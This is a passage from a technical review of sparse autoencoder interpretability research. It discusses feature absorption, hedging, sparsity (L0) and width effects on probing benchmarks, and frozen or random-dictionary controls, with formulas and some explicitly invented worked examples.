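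"A is for Absorption" counted absorption when the dense probe classified the first letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect than the rest. Absorption became more common with greater width and lower L0. It also appeared in the paper's own SAEs, including TopK SAEs, trained on the small models Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. The method also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer.

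Karvonen and colleagues replaced the count with a fraction that covers these cases and works at every layer. Let $M$ be the amount of the first-letter direction that the main latents add to the activation, and $A$ the amount that other latents add. When the main latents do not supply the full amount, the score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. If the main latents add 3 units and the others 1, the score is 0.25. With the paper's settings, $A$ includes every other active latent that points even slightly along the first-letter direction, so some of it may be accidental overlap. Differences between SAEs are therefore easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

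Poor training can also make absorption look low. In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. The team concluded that a large share of dead latents had caused the earlier result. An SAE with few live latents is effectively narrower, so it has fewer specific latents that could cause absorption.

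### What this predicts for a probe

Suppose half of all texts contain a concept, and the SAE has a general latent for it that is never active on other texts. Five specific latents each absorb a different 5% of all texts, leaving the general latent inactive on half of the positives. Its recall, the share of positives on which it is active, falls to 50%. A probe using only the general latent still classifies all the negatives and half the positives correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Adding each specific latent raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, so a probe using all six latents reaches 100%.

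More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of texts with the concept, $a$ the share of those texts on which the general latent is silent, and $j$ the number of absorbing latents, all of equal size. A probe with the general latent and $m-1$ of the others has an accuracy of

$$1-\pi a\left(1-\frac{m-1}{j}\right)\qquad\text{for } m\le j+1$$

If a wider SAE has a larger $a$ and a larger $j$, width hurts the smallest probes most. In the following invented comparison, $\pi$ is 0.5 throughout:

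| Probe size $m$ | Narrow SAE: two latents absorb 20% of the positives | Wide SAE: five latents absorb 50% of the positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Splitting also predicts lower accuracy for a one-latent probe, but a different accuracy curve as $m$ increases. If a wide SAE replaces the general latent with two latents that each cover half of the cases, a one-latent probe again reaches 75% accuracy, but $m=2$ is enough to reach 100%.

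A low score at $m=1$ is not enough to show splitting or absorption, because the language model may never have had a single direction for the concept. But we would expect the gap between small and large probes to grow as SAEs get wider only if the SAE itself breaks up the concept.

A large probe may also fail to recover the lost accuracy. If 500 latents share the absorbed half of the positives, a probe with 128 latents still has an accuracy of only 81%. This could well happen with first letters, since any common word can have its own latent. Ranking latents by difference in means can also leave out useful ones. A latent that is active on only a tenth of the positives has a small difference unless its values are high, so unrelated latents that happen to correlate with the label may rank above it.

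Averaging over a whole text, however, makes a probe less sensitive to absorption. Suppose the general latent has an independent 50% chance of failing to fire on each token that expresses a concept. In a text with ten such tokens, the chance that it fails on all of them is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Otherwise, the average is lower than it would be without absorption, but still above zero. Absorption does more damage when the same specific latent fires in place of the general one on every relevant token in a text, or when the probe uses only one token. SAEBench's probing tasks average over texts, while its absorption measure uses single words, so their results can differ even if absorption affects both kinds of concept equally.

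### Eight widths on GPT-2 Small

Leask and colleagues provide one of the cleaner tests of width. They trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents, with 300 million tokens and the same $\lambda$ for all. From 3,072 latents upwards, a 32-fold increase in width, sparsity barely changed (L0 stayed between 42.4 and 43.9), while reconstruction error fell from 1.89 to 1.14.

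Leask and colleagues then fitted one-latent probes on eight datasets, with tasks such as classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the language of a text. If absorption and splitting were the main effects of width, accuracy should have fallen on most of these datasets as width increased. Instead, they describe the relationship as complex and dependent on the dataset. They also plotted probes with 50 latents, the comparison needed to test the prediction, but reported no overall trend for them.

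Gao and colleagues had found that one-latent probes generally improved with width on the same layer of the same model. Their probes read each latent's value before the TopK rule, but absorption would still have affected them. In the proof above, the general latent's value on "short" is $1-\delta$ even before the encoder removes anything, so at full absorption it is zero, as it would be for a word that doesn't start with S. If absorption grew with width in their SAEs too, something else must have improved the probes by more than absorption harmed them.

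If wider SAEs improve probing, new latents are the likely reason. Leask and colleagues compared the decoder directions of SAEs of different widths and added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. They call a latent novel if it has no close match in the narrower SAE. Adding a novel latent usually improved the reconstruction, which suggests that the narrower SAE lacked that information. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents relative to the one with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure", and adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. Probing scores on a task about such a concept should improve with width, at least until the SAE gains the latent.

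The remaining latents of the wider SAE resembled ones that the narrower SAE already had. Some were finer versions of a single latent, but others resembled several latents, as if the SAE had combined them. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a narrow SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. A wide SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one would be active for a blue square.

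This is worse for a probe than absorption, because no general latent for "blue" remains. If half of the images are blue and the three shapes are equally common, the best single latent covers a third of the blue images. A one-latent probe is then 67% accurate, while a probe with three latents can be perfect.

To look for combined latents in practice, the team trained a second, much smaller SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The decomposition is incomplete, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

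Widening an SAE therefore both helps and hurts a one-latent probe, because it adds concepts that the SAE lacked but splits some that it had. The net effect can differ by task. Narrow SAEs also suffer from feature hedging, in which correlated concepts share a latent. The opposing effects of width could explain the mixed results on GPT-2 Small, but they could also explain almost any other pattern. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure absorption for the same concepts they probe. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption only for first letters, and Leask and colleagues did not measure it.

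### Matryoshka SAEs

A different way to test the explanation is to reduce absorption and see whether probes improve. Matryoshka SAEs were designed to keep general latents intact. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all their nested groups of latents:

$$\sum_{g}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{1:n_g}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:n_g}$ is the reconstruction from the first $n_g$ latents alone, and the largest group contains every latent. The first group has few latents, so it reconstructs activations best when they are general, and it must do so without the specific latents outside the group.

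The two-latent example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "short". On "short", the group reconstructs $(1-\delta)f_1$ and misses $\delta f_1+f_2$, for a squared error of $1+\delta^2$. Absorption therefore adds $\delta^2$ to the error and lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so the total loss is lowest at $\delta=\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the general latent loses 5% of its value on "short", whereas in an ordinary SAE it would not activate at all. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench use the BatchTopK rule instead of a penalty, so the exact figure does not apply to them, but the first group's error is still larger if the general latent does not activate on "short". Absorption does not add this error when the general latent appears only in the last group.

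Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption of first-letter features increased only slightly with width in Matryoshka SAEs, but clearly in all the other designs. With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs also did best on most of the benchmark, although their reconstructions were worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. In the paper, the team lists sparse probing among the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs scored best. In its online summary, the team more cautiously describes them as near best on probing, and adds that their advantages are clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or disappear in narrower SAEs.

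The best evidence that absorption affects probing comes from the Matryoshka SAE, which limits absorption and also improves one-latent probes. Its advantages across the benchmark are greatest at the width where other designs have the most absorption. But it also differs from a BatchTopK SAE in that its first groups of latents favour broad, common concepts. The probing tasks test for such concepts, including languages and professions, so a Matryoshka SAE might do better on them even if absorption had no effect.

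The result also depends on the language model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in removing spurious correlations, and the patterns for probing and absorption also differed. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents the labelled concepts too weakly. This explanation is plausible, but it means the benchmark's evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes mainly from one layer of one model.

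The comparison of eight designs by Kantamneni and colleagues adds little here because it used 16-latent probes and SAEs with about 16,000 latents, a size at which the Matryoshka design has less of an advantage.

### Where the explanation runs out

In SAEBench, SAEs with very different amounts of absorption had similar probing scores, which suggests that absorption doesn't largely determine how well one latent predicts a label. Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40% on avoiding absorption and on removing spurious correlations, but probing scores stayed close together. ReLU SAEs, the design with the most absorption, had the best one-latent probes at a width of 65,000, although only with an L0 above 200, where absorption is lower.

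Part of the difference may come from what the tests require. A probe can recognise a text about nursing from any one of several clues, so it can still work when a general latent misses some of them. To remove a concept, however, a researcher has to find all the latents that carry it. Spreading a concept across several latents can therefore make removal fail even when probing accuracy is unchanged. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that an SAE can score well on current evaluations while splitting one of the model's features into several latents. The narrow range of probing scores could also mean that the tasks are too easy or too noisy to separate good latents from mediocre ones.

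The flat curve on Gemma-2-9B is harder to explain by splitting and absorption. The average includes large probes, which can usually combine the latents that a concept is spread across. Splitting and absorption might explain why a wide SAE does no worse than a narrow one at large $m$, but they can't explain why it does no better, since it should also have novel latents. Gains at large $m$ may have cancelled losses at small $m$, or 16,000 latents may already have covered most of the tested concepts.

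A table of scores by width and probe size would distinguish between these possibilities. If losses cancel gains, scores would fall at $m=1$ and rise at $m=128$ as width increases, whereas sufficient coverage would keep them flat at both probe sizes. Karvonen and colleagues scored probes with 1, 2 and 5 latents, but their published comparison of probe sizes covers only the SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and five latents may be too few to recover a concept split across dozens.

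## Whether the sparsity level explains the peaks and flat stretches

Absorption and splitting leave much of the flat width curve unexplained. A badly chosen sparsity level (L0) could also hide what extra latents contribute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026, *Sparse but Wrong*) argue that L0 has a correct value, that an SAE with a higher or lower L0 learns the wrong latents, and that most published SAEs are too sparse. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents mean a worse reconstruction.

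### What a wrong L0 does to the latents

They began with artificial activations built from known features, so they knew the average number of features present at once, which they call the true L0. Their smallest example has five features at right angles to each other, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. One of them, $f_0$, tends to occur with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct solution drifted away from it, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of $f_0$. When $f_0$ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

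The reconstruction error causes this drift. Suppose features $f_i$ and $f_j$ are both present with strength 1, but the SAE has room for only one latent. Tilt the latent for $f_i$ slightly towards $f_j$, so that it points along $f_i+\varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to length one. The error on this crowded input is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

which falls from 1 to 0.80 as $\varepsilon$ goes from 0 to 0.1. On an input that contains only $f_i$, the same tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.01. For small tilts the gain is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the cost to $\varepsilon^2$, so a little mixing always pays if crowded inputs ever occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for any number of features.

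Their proof doesn't quite match their experiment, because it predicts some positive mixing even between uncorrelated features. This is probably because the proof leaves out the offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which the trained SAEs have. An offset can supply the average amount of the missing feature, so mixing then helps only if one feature's presence predicts the other's.

A larger example had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and those for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call these degenerate solutions and say less about their cause. Presumably, when more latents are active than there are features present, many combinations reconstruct the activation equally well, so the correct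 one no longer has a lower error than the others.

Training also corrects an L0 that starts too high more easily than one that starts too low. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE containing the 50 correct features had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually judge new designs by comparing reconstruction at equal L0, and by that measure they would discard the correct SAE. This may partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found that designs with better reconstruction did little to improve probing.

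JumpReLU SAEs behaved similarly on the artificial data, except that their L0 stayed close to the correct 11 over a wide range of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. A probing score plotted against $\lambda$ would therefore have a flat stretch because the SAEs in that range are nearly the same.

### A measure of mixing that needs no labels

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions should resemble each other. The decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average resemblance over all pairs:

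$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ and $n$ is the width. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The formula takes absolute values so that positive and negative mixing don't cancel. If two otherwise unrelated latents each contain a share of 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine is $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an absolute cosine of about 0.017 on average, so even moderate mixing would stand out if it affected enough pairs.

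On the artificial data, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed in roughly the same place when the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, which forces the features to overlap.

### The peak near an L0 of 200

For the test on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. They used 500 million tokens and three random seeds for each L0, and scored the SAEs on the probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. In both models the F1 score peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ starts to climb steeply as L0 falls.

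They also compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, trained on a billion tokens, with L0 values from about 10 to the thousands. Both designs made poor probes at low L0. The lowest $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs kept much more of their probing performance than BatchTopK SAEs did. The paper plots the F1 scores without listing them, but the axis marks for the 16-latent probes on layer 12 run from 0.78 to 0.84, so the whole rise and fall covers roughly 0.06.

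One possible reason BatchTopK SAEs are affected more is that their single threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others, a problem that JumpReLU's separate thresholds can avoid. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. If this explanation is right, a language model has no single correct L0, only a range in which fewer latents have a threshold that is far too low or too high.

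$c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ matches probing performance only loosely. Its curve has a clear minimum for Llama-3.2-1B, but in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B the curve has a long shallow stretch, and its lowest point is in that stretch, away from the probing peak. The rule that fits both models is to take the bend just before the steep rise, but the bend is easier to locate when the probing scores are already known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that their measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one.

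These curves also don't show that mixing causes the poor probes at low L0. An SAE with ten active latents also discards more of the activation, and when a 16-latent probe reads a single token, nearly all its inputs will often be zero. In older experiments by Gao and colleagues, the probes did not depend on which latents were active, yet their scores still rose and then fell with L0. The directions themselves must therefore have been worse at both low and high L0 than in between in those experiments.

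### Do the L0 findings agree?

The four main studies report different curves:

| Study | SAEs | L0 values | Probe | Probing performance as L0 rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | TopK on GPT-2 Small | Up to 512 | Best single latent | Improves, but is worse at 512 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | JumpReLU on Gemma-2-9B | Up to at least 408 | Average over many sizes | Improves throughout |
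| Karvonen and colleagues | Seven designs on Gemma-2-2B | 20 to 1,000 | Mainly one latent | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK on Llama-3.2-1B | About 10 to the thousands | 16 latents | Peaks near 200 |

The range of L0 explains some of the disagreement, since a study that stopped at 200 would show only the rise. But Kantamneni and colleagues had at least one SAE with an L0 of 408 and still found that a higher L0 was better. The design of their SAEs probably matters more. JumpReLU SAEs lose little at high L0 on Gemma-2-2B, so a decline between 200 and 408 could be too small to notice. Gemma-2-9B is also a larger model and may represent more features at once, which would move the peak to a higher L0. Checking this would require SAEs on Gemma-2-9B with an L0 well above 400.

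Probe size could also shift the peak. When several latents contain some of $f_0$, a probe that uses more than one of them can give one a negative weight and subtract part of the shared component. A one-latent probe cannot do this, so mixing should hurt it most. A large probe, however, gains more from having many active latents available. Averaging over $m$, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, combines the two effects.

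SAEBench should be the best place to look for a peak with one-latent probes, but its probing score is noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. One-latent accuracy averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. On the 113-dataset tasks, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 0.004 for one latent and 0.008 for five.

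The noise is large enough that the choice of seed could explain both the peak that SAEBench sometimes shows at a moderate L0 and the main exception, where the widest ReLU SAEs lead on one-latent probing at an L0 above 200. That lead fits the claim that ordinary SAEs are too sparse, but SAEs of other designs in the benchmark did not do as well at an L0 above 200.

The peak that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report is better supported, because 0.06 is several times these thresholds, although Chanin measured the thresholds for accuracy with smaller probes. The peak's exact position is less certain. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, the SAE that scored best with 16-latent probes on these tasks was different for each seed. SAEs with an L0 of 150 and 250 might be just as hard to rank.

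The recommendations differ partly because they serve different purposes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their measures, some of which favour sparser SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at 200 to 250, and found that most public SAEs with a listed L0 have one below 100. Even when the true features are known, one L0 may not suit every purpose. Shi and colleagues note that in Chanin's artificial data, the decoder directions matched the true features best at one L0 and the latents' activity matched best at another.

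### Feature hedging in narrow SAEs

An SAE can also mix features because it has too few latents in total. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on activations with two features. The latent learned the more common feature when the two were independent, but usually learned a mixture when they were correlated.

In one of their cases, $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on another 10%, and $f_2$ never occurs alone. A latent that points exactly along $f_1$ misses $f_2$ whenever it occurs, so its average squared error is 0.10. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards $f_2$ lowers the error to 0.07, the minimum for a single latent whose encoder and decoder share the same direction. The latent then contains 0.3 units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$. It also responds more strongly when $f_2$ is present, which adds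 noise for a probe meant to detect $f_1$.

Hedging and absorption can affect the same pair of features. When an SAE has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", hedging occurs, and the general latent includes part of the "short" feature. Adding a latent for "short" ends the hedging but lets absorption begin, and the general latent then stops firing on that word. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it in this case.

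To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, using random directions and an SAE trained for just as long without new latents as baselines. If an old latent had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It kept falling as width increased to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

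The measure may exaggerate this fall because it averages over all the old latents. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE with 128 latents by 50%, but one with 65,536 by only about 0.1%. Even if each new latent corrected the same number of old ones, the average would drop with width.

L0 had only a minor effect on this measure, although *Sparse but Wrong* describes the mixing at low L0 as a form of hedging. The two results are compatible because, in the artificial data, low L0 caused mixing among features that already had their own latents, and adding more latents would not reveal that mixing.

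Some mixtures may not be errors. Shi and colleagues point out that the language model may itself merge correlated features. An SAE that reproduces such a mixture describes the model correctly, even if it scores worse on a benchmark that has separate labels for the two concepts.

### Could hedging and absorption cancel?

Widening an SAE reduces hedging and increases absorption. If the two effects on probing were about equal, the average score would stay flat even though the latents changed a great deal. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments. Chanin and colleagues describe the trade-off in *Feature Hedging*, but the width comparisons on Gemma-2-9B and in SAEBench did not measure hedging, so they can't show that a decline in hedging offset the effect of more absorption.

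The existing measurements support cancellation more at some widths than at others. Hedging falls most steeply below about 4,000 latents and slowly after that, while absorption keeps growing. Together, these trends should produce a curve that rises, levels off briefly and then declines. SAEBench tested widths from 4,000 to 65,000, which could span the flat stretch. Kantamneni and colleagues tested only widths from 16,000 upwards, where there should be less hedging left to remove. They found a slight decline, which fits this account but is much smaller than a 64-fold increase in width might suggest. However, a larger model may have more features, so 16,000 latents could still be narrow for Gemma-2-9B.

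Probe size is a bigger problem for the idea. Absorption does little harm to large probes, so their scores should rise with width as hedging falls. The average reported by Kantamneni and colleagues includes large probes but doesn't rise with width, so the gains from less hedging are either small at these widths or hidden by losses in small probes.

Matryoshka SAEs provide an indirect check because they reduce absorption at a fixed width. Their inner groups of latents act like narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found that this increases hedging. If absorption and hedging both harm probes, reducing one while increasing the other should produce only a small net gain. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs have a modest lead on probing despite a large lead on absorption, which fits this explanation. Noise or easy tasks would also produce a small lead, so the evidence is inconclusive.

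### Why a width comparison has to re-tune L0

The best L0 depends on the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on their artificial data with 50 features. An SAE this narrow does best to learn the 25 most common features. On average, 7.6 of these are present, compared with 11 of all 50. The latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, although still imperfect because of hedging. Using an L0 of 7.6 for both this SAE and one with 50 latents would therefore be best for the narrow SAE but leave the wide one about 30% too sparse.

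An invented set of AUCs shows what this can do to a width curve:

| L0 | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE | Apparent effect of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.91 | +0.05 |
| Best for each SAE | 0.88 | 0.91 | +0.03 |

A researcher who tested only an L0 of 100 would report a plateau, and one who tested only 50 would report that a wider SAE does worse, even though both comparisons match L0 exactly. Matching removes the drift in L0 that a fixed $\lambda$ can cause, but it doesn't give each width its best setting. Averaging over the three L0 values gives an effect of +0.01, which still understates the benefit of the wide SAE.

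SAEBench could understate the benefit of width. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for the same six L0 values at every width, and their summary of width trends averages over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. If the best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 or more at 32,768 latents, most of the SAEs in that average are too sparse, and those with 65,000 latents are probably further from their best L0 than those with 4,000. Leask and colleagues kept L0 close to 43 at most of their widths on GPT-2 Small, so L0 is well matched across those widths, but 43 may not suit the widest SAEs.

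The 113-dataset study is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it plots width and L0 separately and still finds little effect of width. But its probes improved up to the highest L0 available, so the comparison covers only the rising part of each width's L0 curve and cannot show whether wider SAEs would reach a higher peak. Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 Small grid covered both sides of the peak, and greater width generally helped.

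## Random dictionaries as a control: can the benchmark detect better latents?

Absorption, splitting and a badly chosen L0 can explain a flat curve only if probing scores would rise when the latents improve. The scores may instead be flat because they depend little on the quality of the latents. One check is to score a dictionary that cannot have learned much and compare it with a trained SAE. If the trained SAE scores only slightly higher, the benchmark has little room to show that a wider SAE is better than a narrower one.

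### Freezing half of an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such controls. Each is an SAE that trains in the usual way, except that one half stays at or near its random starting values:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction where it started, while the encoder still learns when to activate each latent.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move a little. After each training step, the cosine between a direction and its starting value must be at least 0.8, and the team moves any direction that has strayed further back to that limit.
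- The frozen encoder keeps its random rows, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The team expected the soft-frozen version to do well because ordinary SAEs also stay close to their starting point early in training. After 5% of its training steps, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely changed.

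The researchers trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. They gave each SAE 32 latents per activation dimension and scored it on SAEBench's probing tasks. The results below are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The frozen parts start from directions drawn uniformly at random.

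| SAE | Share of variance explained | Probe accuracy, $m=1$ | Probe accuracy, $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.268 | 0.709 | 0.779 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The frozen decoder explains one-third as much variance as the trained SAE, but its improvement in accuracy over guessing is 79% as large at $m=1$ and 75% as large at $m=5$.

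A probe reads the values of the latents, which the encoder computes. In both decoder controls the encoder trains freely, so it can still learn which parts of the activation are useful, even though it has to work with random directions. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for probing. On Llama-3-8B, the frozen encoder scored about the same as the frozen decoder. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B it did worse, with an accuracy of 0.638 at $m=1$, against 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.692 for the better of two frozen decoders.

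The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a minimum cosine of 0.8 lets each latent turn by up to 37 degrees. If a latent starts along $u$ and a concept lies along a perpendicular direction $f$, the latent can move to $0.8u+0.6f$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. By comparison, two random directions in Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.012. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary concept, but a partial match may be enough for a probe. They also tried tighter limits, and at a minimum cosine of 0.95, which caps the partial match at about 0.31, the accuracy on Gemma-2-2B at $m=1$ fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. Partial matches therefore probably don't fully explain the soft-frozen decoder's accuracy.

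### The trained SAE's lead

Trained SAEs still beat the controls, usually by more when the probe can use more latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, on all three layers. In five of these six cases, the trained SAE's lead over the best control grew as the number of latents $m$ rose from 1 to 5. On Llama-3-8B, its lead over the frozen decoder in the table grew from 0.057 to 0.095. With five latents, the probe misclassified 12.6% of texts using the trained SAE and 22.1% using the frozen decoder.

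The five-latent comparison is also less noisy. Based on the published standard deviations, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors at $m=1$ and 5.7 at $m=5$. The soft-frozen decoder is harder to distinguish from the trained SAE: the gap is 0.4 standard errors at $m=1$ and 1.2 at $m=5$. At $m=1$, the team found trained SAEs significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons with controls. Three seeds are too few to detect small differences, so the other nine comparisons don't show that the controls are equally good.

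Some other measures separate trained SAEs from the controls more clearly. Explained variance did so in all 30 comparisons. Descriptions of the trained SAE's latents predicted their activity with an average accuracy of 0.90, while only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. But the soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. It also matched the trained SAE on a test of causal editing, in which researchers change latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.720, the soft-frozen decoder 0.728 and the frozen decoder at most 0.562. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

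A measure can also separate SAEs without tracking their quality. Chanin found that SAEBench's spurious correlation score fell as BatchTopK SAEs trained for longer, even at a standard setting with ten latents switched off, and recommends that researchers stop using the score. This weakens one of the contrasts in SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs led on this score while probing results stayed close together. Their lead on absorption is unaffected, since Chanin did not audit that measure.

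### Two kinds of luck

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. They could mean that the correlation exists only in the labelled sample and disappears on new texts, or that a random direction really does line up with the concept, so the correlation persists.

To estimate the size of sample coincidences, take $n$ independent random latents and $N$ labelled texts. The correlation between one latent and the labels has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the largest of the $n$ correlations is roughly

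$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N}}$$

With 1,024 texts, this gives 0.14 for 16,384 latents and 0.16 for a million, though the approximation is slightly high at these widths. If the latents are normally distributed and the classes are equal in size, the best latent would seem to classify the texts with an accuracy of about 0.56 in the narrow dictionary and 0.57 in the wide one. The extra width inflates the score by only about 0.01 because the maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of latents.

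Held-out scoring removes most of this inflation, because on new texts an unrelated latent has an expected correlation of zero and an expected accuracy of 0.5. SAEBench and Kantamneni and colleagues both score their probes this way, so coincidences in the sample can't explain the 0.7 that the frozen controls reach. The best-latent loss of Gao and colleagues is more vulnerable to such coincidences because it takes the minimum over every latent. Some bias returns if a researcher uses test scores to choose between SAEs or settings.

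A random encoder row can happen to point partly along the direction that separates the two classes, and this real alignment persists on new texts. In $d$ dimensions, the best cosine among $n$ random rows is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln n/d}$, the same formula with the number of dimensions in place of the number of texts. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.092 for 16,384 latents and 0.110 for a million.

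As an invented example, suppose that activations vary equally in all directions and that the class averages lie ten standard deviations apart, so a dense probe is almost perfect. Along the best random row, the averages are 0.92 standard deviations apart in the narrow dictionary and 1.10 in the wide one, which gives accuracies on new texts of 0.68 and 0.71. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figures will differ. The example still suggests that random latents can score well above guessing, and that making the dictionary 64 times as wide adds only about 0.03, so we would expect a shallow width curve from them too.

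### A dictionary read from the output matrix

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, compared a trained SAE with a dictionary that needs no training of its own. They took it from the language model's unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token and turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They kept only whether each entry is positive or negative and grouped tokens with similar patterns of signs. Each group defines a concept by the dimensions on which its tokens agree, and an activation scores highly on the concept if its own signs match on those dimensions. The team merged the groups into 16,000 concepts and compared them with a public SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 3-4B:

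| Probe size $m$ | Trained SAE | Sign dictionary | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 100% |

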